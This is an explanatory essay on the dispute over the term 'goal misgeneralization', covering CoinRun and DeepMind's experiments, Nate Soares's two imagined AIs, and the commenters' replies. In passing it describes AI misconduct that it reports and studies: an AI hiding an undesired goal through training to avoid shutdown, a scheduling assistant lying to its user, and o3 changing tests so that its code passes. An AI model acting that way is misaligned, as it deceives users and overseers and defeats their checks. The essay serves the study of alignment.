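# Nate Soares's "Misgeneralization as a misnomer" and the dispute over the term "goal misgeneralization"

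## How "goal misgeneralization" got its name and its definitions, 2019 to 2022

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed the name, and two research papers spread it in 2022. In April 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, objected to the word in a short essay, "Misgeneralization as a misnomer", which named a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. Soares agreed that AI systems can end up pursuing the wrong thing, but he thought that the word lumped two failures together and made people picture an AI that had held the intended concept all along and merely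 extended it wrongly.

Whether Soares was right depends partly on what the term "goal misgeneralization" was for. It followed about three years of argument over what to call the problem, much of it about how much to assume about what goes on inside a trained system.

In reinforcement learning, developers let a program (the "agent") act in an environment such as a video game, and a formula gives its behaviour a score, called the reward. Over millions of steps, an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the agent, and the reward can only shape behaviour in situations that come up during training. When the agent is used, it will meet situations that differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, a robot that learned to walk in a simulator has to cope with slightly different physics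 outside it. The agent's behaviour in new situations depends on what it happened to learn.

### Optimizers, heuristics and too many names

The debate over names starts with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. They worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the reward. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the definition is mechanistic, meaning that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities according to some objective. Observing behavior is therefore not enough to identify one, since an agent could behave exactly as if it were trying to collect keys and still not be a mesa-optimizer if it does no internal search.

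*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) credits Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, with a distinction that remained through all the later changes in terminology. In a new situation, a model may stop being competent, or it may stay competent but pursue an objective other than the one it was trained on. Mikulik concluded that more robustness is sometimes worse, because if the objective is wrong, you might prefer a system that gets totally confused.

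Matthew Barnett thought that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow to cover the danger people were worried about. He argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* that humans would not qualify, since very little of what they do is explicit search against an explicit objective, yet humans can plainly be dangerous. He also gave the example of a maze game in which an agent uses keys to open chests. An observer would say that the agent plans its moves to get more keys, but a small neural network could produce the same moves with the crude rule of going to a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which applies however the agent works internally and which people in the discussion traced to Hjalmar Wijk and Paul Christiano. A follow-up in January 2020, *Malign generalization without internal search*, made the same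 case with an agent that only switches between heuristics, or rules of thumb. Such an agent's capabilities can carry over to new situations even if its objective does not.

In reply to Barnett, one of the 2019 paper's co-authors granted that "mesa-optimization" assumed too much, but thought that a term free of theory would be too limiting. He suspected that a solution would come from taking an opinionated view of how agents are structured, and that goals would be part of that view. Another commenter described the risk using the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for treating a thing as having a goal whenever this helps to predict what it does. On that reading, the danger is that a system's capabilities generalize while its objective, in this sense, does not. The same commenter pointed out that the choice of definition affects what researchers do. If they believe that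 every dangerous model has an explicit objective stored in its weights, they will build tools to find it, and those tools will probably fail on a dangerous model without one.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger defined an agent as "objective robust" if its behavioural objective (the goal an observer would ascribe to it) fits the reward it was trained on, and "capability robust" if it pursues that objective well even in deployment. He reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers. People had also been using that phrase for the general case in which capabilities generalize but objectives do not, and he asked them to call it a failure of objective robustness.

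### Two framings, June 2021

The terminology was still not quite settled in June 2021, when Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco published a discussion of it alongside their own experiments. They described two ways of framing the problem that kept people talking past each other.

The approach they called objective-focused centres on what objective the model holds. Making AI safe then splits into the problem of finding a reward that would lead to good behaviour in every situation and the problem of making sure the model's own objective matches that reward. Hubinger's work takes this approach.

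Shah favoured the other framing, which they called generalization-focused. It concerns only how the model's behaviour carries over from training to other situations. The aim is to get the desired behaviour in training, then make sure that the model never does anything catastrophic elsewhere. One practical argument for this framing is that how a reward would score behaviour in situations that never arise in training has no influence on the trained model, so there is little point in perfecting the reward for those situations.

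Koch and Langosco also found a technical problem with the objective-focused framing, at least where it relies on behavioural objectives. Hubinger's definition recovers the objective by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be maximizing. If the procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally, there will always be some objective on which the agent scores perfectly, and that objective is probably just a restatement of its behaviour. No agent could then fail at its own objective, so every failure of competence would count as a failure of objective. If the procedure instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which oddities are mistakes and which are strange preferences, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Restricting the data to what the agent did in training doesn't help either, because many objectives fit the same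 finite record but imply different behaviour afterwards.

Another worry was that powerful systems may not have simple objectives at all, and might instead run on a complicated mix of heuristics that happened to do well in training. The generalization-focused framing is meant to include this possibility. It covers a model with a misaligned goal that only shows after a distribution shift, including a model that deliberately hides the goal. It also covers a model with no real goal, whose heuristics still produce capable behaviour after the shift, but not the behaviour its designers want. The framing treats both cases as the same problem of preventing very bad behaviour in situations that training never covered.

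Without some account of what is inside the model, failures of competence and failures of objective lie on a spectrum with no sharp boundary. Koch and Langosco kept the two labels because the ends of the spectrum differ so much in danger. An inept model causes accidents, while a capable one with the wrong objective can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They also thought the objective-focused framing would still be useful if models turn out to plan with internally represented goals that researchers can find. They said they were not satisfied with the terms.

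### CoinRun

Their experiments produced the standard example of the problem. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end. Then they moved the coin to random but reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped through the levels well, but it generally ignored the coin, except when it bumped into it by accident, and carried on to the end of the level.

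The test could be considered unfair, because the coin and the end of the level were in the same place throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from experience which one the reward was for. The researchers raise this point themselves and say that it is exactly what makes the problem hard. In realistic environments, too, some proxy (a stand-in that goes along with the real target) will usually track the reward in training and may stop tracking it later. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Even 2% cut the rate at which agents skipped the coin and went to the end to roughly a third.

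In a companion experiment with no right answer, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem in a maze had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star. The team also built Barnett's game, training an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

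The 2022 version of the paper adds a test that complicates the simple reading of CoinRun. The training method uses an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward lies ahead. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, so the critic had learned to use the end of the level as a proxy for reward. To check whether the actor would head for the end wall and stay there, as those estimates would suggest, the team made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, past the spot where the critic's estimate was highest.

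So the actor's proxy was "move right" and the critic's was "get to the wall", and neither was to get the coin. Before the wall test, "get to the end of the level" had looked like a good description of the agent's goal because it fit everything the agent had done so far. It is hard to see how anyone could have told these descriptions apart by watching ordinary levels, and a finer test might show that "move right" also covers more than one possible goal.

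### The new name

The 2021 version of the paper used the term "objective robustness failures". The 2022 version, usually cited as Langosco et al., uses "goal misgeneralization" throughout. Langosco and colleagues say they took the term from a forthcoming paper by Shah and his DeepMind colleagues, and they thank Shah for proposing it. They say they adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. In a footnote, they explain that they avoided the older language of mesa-optimization because they wanted to stress the connection with generalization to new situations and did not want to depend on any notion of optimization.

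Misspecification, also called specification gaming, occurs when the reward favours behaviour that the designers did not want. In a 2016 example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the system scores on the reward it was trained on, which is well when it exploits a misspecified reward and badly under goal misgeneralization.

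That works when the reward is a formula. When the reward comes from human raters, it is much harder to say how they would have scored an unexpected answer, and the DeepMind team soon found a borderline case in the language model InstructGPT.

### Two definitions

Koch and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning. Their definition concerns an agent trained to maximize a reward R, which assigns a number to each step from one state through an action to the next, and then placed in an environment where something has changed. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now gets low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different objective" R′. R is the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. The definition requires both low test reward and behaviour that is goal-directed in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance, meaning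 that describing the agent as pursuing R′ must help to predict what it does. The researchers do not assume that the agent represents R′ internally, though it may.

The 2022 version tries to make "goal-directed" measurable, with a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. Take a trajectory τ, meaning a record of what a system did. Compute how probable τ would be if an agent had produced it, averaging over many candidate rewards:

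p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R)

Here η(R) is the prior weight on each reward, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory for an agent that pursues R but sometimes acts at random, averaged over possible rates of random action. p_dev(τ) is the same trajectory's probability under a "device", a fixed table from observations to actions with no goal. If p_agt(τ) is much larger than p_dev(τ), the system counts as goal-directed.

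The team tested this on a grid of squares. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to the correct goal. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route got 0.0674. This sorts the paths correctly, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers had constructed the paths by hand to represent the different failures. They admit that useful priors over objectives are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For anything like a language model, whether a system "appears to optimize" something is still a matter of judgement.

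DeepMind's paper followed in October 2022 and covered a much wider range of systems. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the paper's central example, in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent shares the environment with an "expert" that visits the spheres in that order, and it learns that following the expert earns reward. After training, the team swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept doing so even though it could observe the negative reward it was collecting.

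This agent is better evidence than most of the early demonstrations because nobody set out to make it misgeneralize. It came from an earlier project on how agents learn from one another. In the discussion under *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a member of the team recalled that some of the other demonstrations had taken a lot of adjusting. In one, the agent was supposed to learn to collect shields against monsters but learned to dodge the monsters instead, so the team made them faster. The same post extends the concept beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system whose goal matched the intended one in training but differs from it later. For example, the language model Gopher saw ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask for the values first. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?".

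The definition in the DeepMind paper is correspondingly broad. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of robustness in which a learned program does well in training situations but badly in new ones because it competently pursues a goal its designers did not want. The model must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which excludes plain incompetence. A CoinRun agent that could not have reached the moved coin if it had tried would not count, even if "move right" described its behaviour well. The team also dropped some candidate examples that did not look goal-directed enough. They had guessed that a model trained to summarize news might invent facts when given essays that contained none, and sometimes it did, but overall the model just seemed to be doing weird things.

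Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the model need not have any internal representation of a goal, as long as its behaviour is consistent with pursuing one. Gopher's redundant question therefore counts as goal misgeneralization, whatever produced it. So would the behaviour of a hypothetical AI at the far end of their range of examples, which pursues an undesired goal, understands that its designers would penalize it for showing this, and therefore behaves throughout training just like the AI they meant to build.

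## What Soares argued in April 2023

Soares posted *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* on the forum LessWrong on 6 April 2023. The short post centers on two imaginary AIs that behave alike in training and then go wrong in different ways.

Both AIs look as if they are trying to make people happy. They tell jokes, buy flowers and listen when someone needs to talk. In one case (the wrong-concept case), the AI does care about happiness, but its concept of happiness differs slightly from ours. The difference doesn't show while the AI is weak, because jokes and flowers make people happy by either concept. Once it is powerful, it forces each human into a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates.

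In the other (the mixed-goals case), the AI had various goals, such as basic desires for energy and memory, but happiness was never one of them. In training, these goals happened to balance in a way that led the AI to make people happy. Soares doesn't explain how, but one possibility is that the AI cheers people up because cheerful people keep it running. When the AI leaves training and becomes more capable, the balance changes, and it uses most of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

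Soares notes that the list is not exhaustive. An AI might want something else entirely and pretend to care about happiness because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. Or its goals might change a lot as it reflects and modifies itself. The wrong concept and the mixed goals can also occur together, in an AI that uses most of its resources for memory and energy but keeps a small share for drugged, vaguely human shells. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes a hypothetical AI much like the one that pretends to care, so the term already covered more than the two failures Soares wanted to distinguish.

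Soares uses happiness only as an example and asks readers not to aim an AI at it. In the long run he would aim for "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought it through. In the short run he recommends the more modest goal of a "pivotal act", a limited feat that ends the period of acute danger from AI.

### Why the two cases need different solutions

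In the wrong-concept case, developers have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme situations. They can't test those situations beforehand, because an AI powerful enough to do things its developers can't will also be able to reach states of the world that they can't. In the mixed-goals case, the AI has a mix of drives that happens to produce the right behaviour in training, rather than a single concept that developers could correct. They would have to get it to care about one thing in particular.

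Soares had already raised that last problem in a 2022 review of other people's research plans, using the example of an AI built to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, so the example mostly removes the wrong-concept problem. He still thought that nobody had any idea how to build such an AI. Training could make it good at producing diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to do something else once its abilities grew rapidly.

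The same review contains an exchange with the researcher Stuart Armstrong that illustrates the difference between the two problems. Armstrong was working on how an AI should extend a concept to new situations. His team had built a test from images of faces with words written on them. In the labelled examples, the expression and the word always agreed. The algorithm was supposed to detect that either feature could explain the labels, then ask a human about a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Soares thought this was worth doing because it would help developers indicate which concept they meant. But it would help only if they could get a powerful AI to pursue that concept at all, and he didn't see how the method contributed to that.

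In an earlier post on what he means by making AI "aimable", Soares predicted that the first minds humans build will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that holds the goal and could be swapped for the right one. He expects a superintelligence to reorganize itself around some objective eventually, but by then it won't let anyone change that objective. He therefore regards the wrong-concept case as almost the optimistic one, because it assumes that the AI has a single clean concept in place of happiness, and he doubts that training produces one by default.

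### The argument about the word

Soares thinks that "misgeneralization" is misleading in both cases but fits the mixed-goals case worst. He argues by analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured primates with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an animal spreads its genes through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Some of those primates became clever and invented condoms. They had at most a partial grasp of the concept of genetic fitness, and they were not aiming at it. They wanted things like food and sex, which led to offspring in their old environment but do so much less reliably in a world of contraception and junk food. To Soares, saying that they misgeneralized wrongly suggests that they had been pursuing genetic fitness all along and then extended the concept in some strange way.

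The analogy is less helpful for the wrong-concept case, and Soares doesn't explain why the word is misleading there. Presumably it is misleading because the AI makes no mistake by its own standards. It never held our concept of happiness, and it applies its own concept correctly when it chooses the opiates. But this AI does carry a concept from training into new situations, so the word is at least roughly apt.

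Soares rejects the picture of an AI that had the right concept and extended it wrongly. He does not dispute that capabilities can generalize while goals do not, which is what the term means. In a 2022 post, he wrote that capabilities generalize better than alignment does, and called this one of the central technical problems of alignment. He argued that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training pushes it towards general competence from many directions, while nothing comparable pushes its objectives towards the ones its developers want. He predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI becomes very good at things far outside its training and its good behaviour falls apart. Apes and condoms are the central analogy in that post too, and he also wrote that a system's alignment "will fail to generalize".

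Evolution was also part of the case for the term. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out that humans care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They use this to explain why a trained system might learn a proxy, which is often simpler than the true objective and often gives more frequent feedback. An animal eats every day, for example, but it may take years to find out whether its young survive. They also cite earlier work in which learners with limited experience did better on the true objective when their training rewarded a proxy instead.

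Both sides agree on the facts about humans, including that our ancestors weren't trying to maximize genetic fitness. Langosco and colleagues treat fitness as the intended objective and food as the behavioural one, and their definition never required the learner to represent the intended objective. Soares objects to what the word "misgeneralization" makes people imagine, which a definition can't entirely control.

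Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of AI doom at about 5%, argued in March 2023 that the comparison with evolution was a bad guide to AI. He was replying to a podcast interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn on evolution to explain why he expected AI to end humanity. Pope argued that evolution selects genomes, which set up the brain's learning process and reward circuits but don't directly determine what a person goes on to learn. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, directly adjusts what the network has learned. He also argued that each modern human is a new learner raised in the modern environment from the start, rather than an ancestral human who has moved to a new one. On his account, people who like ice cream ate some, found it rewarding and wanted more, which is ordinary reward learning rather than a failure to generalize. Pope also put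 "misgeneralized" in quotation marks, but for a different reason than Soares later would.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that AI agents will eventually move beyond their curated training data and keep learning in the world. Developers will then have chosen the reward mechanism but not the individual rewards, just as evolution did. This argument seems right for systems that keep learning after release, but much less relevant to systems whose training has stopped.

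Pope's objection doesn't refute Soares's point about the word "misgeneralization". Soares needs only one clear case in which a learner ends up with goals that merely correlated with the target, and Pope agrees that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. The objection does more to weaken the forecast that AI will go the same way. Evolution could not attach rewards to a concept that no ancestral human had, but an AI will presumably have some concept of human values while training is still shaping its goals. That doesn't settle whether training will tie its goals to that concept, which is the question Soares cared about most.

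### The "skill issue"

Soares worried that people who treat the two cases as one would find it easier to dismiss both. He had often met people who considered the wrong-concept case a "skill issue" that an AI would outgrow once it was smart enough to know what "make people happy" means. Language models made this view more tempting, because GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before, could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy.

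Soares accepts that an AI capable enough to transform the world will probably be able to work out what humans mean by happiness, but he argues that this doesn't make it care. Suppose that developers reward an AI when it makes people happy, and separately teach a system to observe the world and learn what people mean by the word. The rewards shape what the AI pursues, which may differ in extreme situations from the concept that the other training lets it explain, even though the developers used the word "happy" for both.

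In a footnote, Soares allows that an AI's understanding may be a real obstacle for CEV, the goal he would ultimately want. People have written far less about what an ideal universe would be like than about happy people, so an AI might struggle to form any representation of CEV. He doesn't think a first AI should aim for it anyway.

Soares had made the same argument in 2022 about language models that handle moral dilemmas as well as they handle other questions. He wrote that chimps are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of genetic fitness. He also considered whether this made his view unfalsifiable. He answered that he was listing in advance what he would not count as evidence, and that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. But he conceded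 that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived, so people who were still sceptical would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. This means that the next few years of language models could do little to settle the argument.

The post gives little evidence that the word causes the mistake. Soares reports his own conversations and doesn't name anyone who reasoned from "misgeneralization" to "skill issue". At least one prominent use of the term is evidence against his claim. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind imagine an AI that schedules a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learns to book restaurants, when the intended goal was to arrange meetings wherever she prefers. After the pandemic starts, the AI knows that she would rather have a video call, but it pushes the restaurant anyway and tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. This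 AI understands her wishes and pursues something else, and Shah and colleagues present it as a straightforward example of goal misgeneralization. When they discuss remedies, they suggest that if a model knows its actions aren't what people intended but takes them anyway, researchers might be able to find that knowledge inside it.

### The paper Soares named

Soares accuses only one paper of mixing the two cases, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. They have revised it several times, so his accusation has to be checked against the version available in early 2023.

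Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use "goal misgeneralization" in the usual way and distinguish it from failures of competence. Unlike the DeepMind team, they focus mainly on internally represented goals, meaning outcomes that the system represents and selects its actions to bring about. They insist that future networks will have many such goals, but not that existing ones do. Since they make claims about what is inside the AI, Soares can fairly ask what exactly they think is there.

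Their rule of thumb is that a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. They give three reasons why a misaligned goal might do so:

- The reward may be misspecified in the same way across many tasks. If human supervisors reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, for example, a system could learn to be as convincing as possible instead of truthful.
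- The system may fixate on the feedback mechanism itself, and try to maximize the number that a supervisor records.
- Some feature of the environment may happen to go along with reward. Many tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring more of them.

They trace the known small-scale examples of goal misgeneralization to accidental correlations of the kind in the last item.

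This list sorts failures by how a bad goal gets into the system, while Soares sorts them by what the system ends up with, so the categories don't correspond. For example, supervisors who reward convincing falsehoods might give an AI a warped concept of honesty, or a sound concept of honesty but also a competing desire to persuade people.

Both of his cases appear in a single paragraph of the paper. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say that a system may learn several goals, some aligned and some not, which interact in complicated ways in new situations, much as people's psychological drives conflict. That is close to the mixed-goals case, except that some of the goals may be the right ones. They then imagine a system that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, its search for new ways to make money will probably find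 some that it considers honest and we would not. Here a flawed concept and a competing goal together cause the failure, like the combination Soares mentions in passing.

So he is right that they don't separate the two. They never say that a flawed concept and a jumble of goals might need different remedies, and their survey of research on goal misgeneralization lists one set of approaches for the whole problem: training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour, and tools for inspecting what networks have learned. But the paper is unlikely to leave readers thinking that the problem will go away as models get smarter. In discussing honesty, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that small flaws in a concept become more dangerous as a system gets better at finding unusual strategies.

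The paper better supports Soares's point about the mental picture the term creates. Its discussion of how goals carry over to new situations includes humans who evolved to seek approval from the people around them and now seek it from millions of strangers on social media. These people do have a goal, and they apply it more widely. In an earlier version from 2022, Ngo had tied the goal misgeneralization problem to a late phase of training in which AIs apply their existing goals on a much larger scale. A reader who learned the term from these passages could easily picture every case this way, including the primates with condoms, even though the picture doesn't fit them.

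## How commenters answered

Several commenters on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* agreed with Soares that an AI can behave well in training and then go wrong for different reasons, but they were less sure that the word was the problem. Much of the discussion was about what "misgeneralization" means and whether his two cases differ.

### Whose mistake it is

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, had been using the term himself. He thought that he and Soares understood both "mis" and "generalization" differently. Soares treats generalizing as a mental act in which an agent applies a concept it already has to a new situation. To Byrnes, generalization just means that a system gets its rewards in some situations and then acts in others. Whatever determines its actions in the new situations is, by definition, how it generalized.

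Byrnes also thought that Soares took "mis" to mean that the AI gets something wrong by its own standards, or perhaps by some objective standard of correct generalization. Byrnes instead measured the error against what the programmer intended. If a programmer wants her code to do X and it does Y, she will say that it did the wrong thing, and nobody will take her to mean that it misunderstood something. On this reading, the example of primates using condoms is not an objection to the term, because the term implies nothing about what the primates had in mind. Byrnes accepted that people could fall into the confusion Soares described, but said he hadn't checked whether anyone had.

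The commenter Joe thought Byrnes had the meaning right but found the word unhelpful, because it suggests too strongly that one generalization is naturally correct. He compared Byrnes's usage to "misbehave" rather than "misfire". A child who misbehaves may only have done something that adults dislike, while a gun that misfires has failed to work. Joe didn't think it was entirely wrong to have started using "misgeneralization" in the "misbehave" sense, but he doubted that it helped people think clearly.

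Joe's worry seems reasonable in the case of CoinRun, where going for the coin is correct only because the designers wanted it. Someone who hears that the agent misgeneralized could easily think that it would have gone for the coin by default if nothing had interfered.

Another commenter tried to supply the missing standard, arguing that infinite data and training time should produce an ideal implementation of the objective, so "misgeneralization" can refer to the ways a model falls short of that ideal before then. But the same commenter pointed out that objectives such as predicting the next word of human writing make no sense beyond the data that humans produce, which is always limited. Such objectives have no perfect generalization to fall short of, which leaves Byrnes's standard, the programmer's intention, as the usable one.

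Joe suggested "malgeneralization" instead, for an outcome that is unwanted rather than incorrect. Neither Byrnes nor Joe himself was immediately convinced. Joe worried that people would take it as short for "malicious", "malign" or "malevolent" generalization. That reading would be misleading, since neither of the AIs Soares describes means any harm. It would also bring the term close to "malign generalization", which Barnett had preferred in 2019.

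In April 2025, Byrnes restated Soares's objection on *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of short notes, and mentioned that a few people were trying to get "goal malgeneralization" to catch on. He thought the new term seemed like an improvement and said he might start using it. He had earlier given the clearest defence of "misgeneralization", so this was a concession about the word's connotations, although he didn't say that it had misled anyone.

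### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

One commenter defended the term on different grounds, arguing that "goal" refers to the behavioural objective, the goal that observers ascribe to a system, and not to any innate goal. In CoinRun, "wants the coin" no longer accurately described the agent once the coin moved. The commenter thought that the term was partly an attempt to avoid difficult questions about real goals, because people in machine learning are averse to philosophy.

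The commenter compared this to an image classifier that is supposed to recognize huskies but learns to detect snow. As long as all the huskies in its training pictures stand in snow, "recognizes huskies" and "detects snow" are both accurate descriptions of what it does. When someone shows it a husky on grass, only the second is accurate. The commenter called this "concept misgeneralization". The comparison is good because few people would imagine that the classifier had first learned what a husky was and then extended the idea wrongly.

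*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) considers a similar position. It judged that examples up to then had conclusively shown only behavioural goal misgeneralization. But it adds that the distinction between behavioural and "actual" goal misgeneralization may be misplaced, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves this way is functionally misaligned whatever its internal representations.

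That seems right for someone deciding whether a system is safe to release. It is less useful for someone who has to repair the system, which is what Soares was concerned with. Langosco and colleagues allow the behavioural objective R′ to be any function that assigns numbers to what happens. An AI that wants energy and memory in some proportion therefore has a single behavioural objective, for example

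R′ = a · energy + b · memory

where a and b are the weights it gives to each. An AI with a warped concept of happiness has a single behavioural objective too. A definition of this kind can't separate the wrong-concept case from the mixed-goals case, because the difference between them is inside the AI. The behavioural defence answers Soares's complaint about the mental picture, but it only defines away his complaint that people lump two problems together.

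### Which of the cases counts

A commenter who helped write the Langosco definition gave the most serious reply to the complaint that the term lumps two problems together. This commenter did not count the wrong-concept case as goal misgeneralization. If developers reward an agent for making humans happy, and it does so in an unintended way by drugging them, then "the RL agent is doing fine on the training objective". The commenter called this misspecification and applied "misgeneralization" only to the mixed-goals case. The commenter agreed with Soares that the two problems need different solutions, but on this view the field already had a separate word for each.

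The commenter also believed that the paper Soares criticized used the term in the same way, but had not reread it carefully. This is only partly right. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with misspecification, but its definition does not depend on how the training reward would score the result.

Byrnes has used "goal misgeneralization" in two ways. In 2023 he used it for behaviour in new situations that goes against the programmer's intention. In 2025 he noticed that it was more or less a synonym for what he had been calling inner misalignment. He uses that term for agents with a learned component that estimates how good a plan is, when those estimates disagree with the reward the plan would eventually get.

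| Definition of goal misgeneralization | Wrong-concept case (opiates) | Mixed-goals case (energy and memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues: low reward in a new situation, because the agent capably pursues another objective | Only if the training reward would score the opiate outcome low; otherwise misspecification | Yes, if the reward would score a universe with little happiness low |
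| Shah and colleagues: competent pursuit of an undesired goal despite correct feedback | Yes, if the feedback only had to be correct in the situations that training covered | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ngo and colleagues: competent pursuit of a high-level goal other than the intended one | Yes | Yes, if a mixture counts as a goal |
| Byrnes in 2023: behaviour in new situations that goes against the programmer's intention | Yes | Yes |
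| Byrnes in 2025: learned estimates of a plan's value that disagree with its eventual reward | Only if the training reward would score the opiate outcome low | Yes, if the reward would score a universe with little happiness low |

Soares never says how the training reward would have scored people on opiates in cells, and two of these definitions depend on it. Suppose one lab rewards its AI for measured pleasure in people's brains, and another rewards its AI when people say they are happy with how their year has gone. If jokes and flowers earn the same scores in both labs, training could produce the same AI in each, and both copies could then drug everyone. By those two definitions, the failure would be misspecification in the first lab, where the reward formula scores this outcome high, and goal misgeneralization in the second, where the formula scores it low.

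The two AIs are identical inside and do the same thing. The labels differ only because the two formulas would have scored a situation differently, but that situation never came up in training, so the difference can't have affected what either AI learned. To solve its problem, the first lab would have to correct its formula and, like the second lab, get situations resembling the opiate outcome into training. So the Langosco definition separates two kinds of failure, but not the two Soares had in mind, which differ in what the AI ends up wanting.

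If the reward comes from human ratings, it may not even be clear what score the opiate outcome would get. People who read a description of the cells beforehand would presumably rate it very low, while the drugged people inside might rate it high, and the training doesn't determine whose rating counts. The commenter who helped write the definition conceded something close to this, saying that extending a reward function beyond the situations in training is generally sketchy. The commenter added that an agent may come to care about things outside the environment on which the reward is defined, which is another flaw in the definition, but knew of no other definition without flaws of a similar size.

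### The InstructGPT case

Shah and colleagues met this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model would still give detailed advice on the best ways to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model competently does something that should have earned a low reward. But during training, OpenAI had told the labellers who judged the model's answers to put helpfulness ahead of the other two criteria. They might have rated the advice highly, in which case the behaviour would be specification gaming.

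The DeepMind team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that labellers' scores for such answers would have varied widely. The team suggested that the classification could depend on whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the advice would be goal misgeneralization, and otherwise it would be specification gaming.

But labellers may disagree. If six in ten would have preferred a refusal, the advice counts as goal misgeneralization by majority vote, but a slightly different sample of labellers could reverse that classification for the same model. OpenAI also trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. It would give any answer a score, but the score would be an extrapolation wherever the labellers hadn't judged anything similar. The DeepMind team expects this kind of classification to get harder as systems become more complicated. When Ngo and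 colleagues cite the example, they call it a conjectured case of goal misgeneralization rather than misspecification and don't mention the labellers' instructions.

In 2025 Byrnes raised a similar problem about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests its code had to pass. People were calling this "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, but Byrnes pointed out that o3 receives no reward while a customer is using it. Perhaps cheating had earned rewards in training. Or perhaps OpenAI had made cheating impossible in training but had still pushed the model to pursue results ruthlessly, which then generalized into cheating when customers used it. Customers would see the same behaviour either way, and people outside OpenAI couldn't tell which explanation was true.

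### Whether there are two cases

Others doubted that Soares had found two kinds of failure. One commenter used the word "shmappiness" for whatever an AI actually pursues when it appears to pursue happiness. On this view, both of Soares's AIs pursue shmappiness from the start and become more dangerous as they get stronger. They differ only in which variety they pursue.

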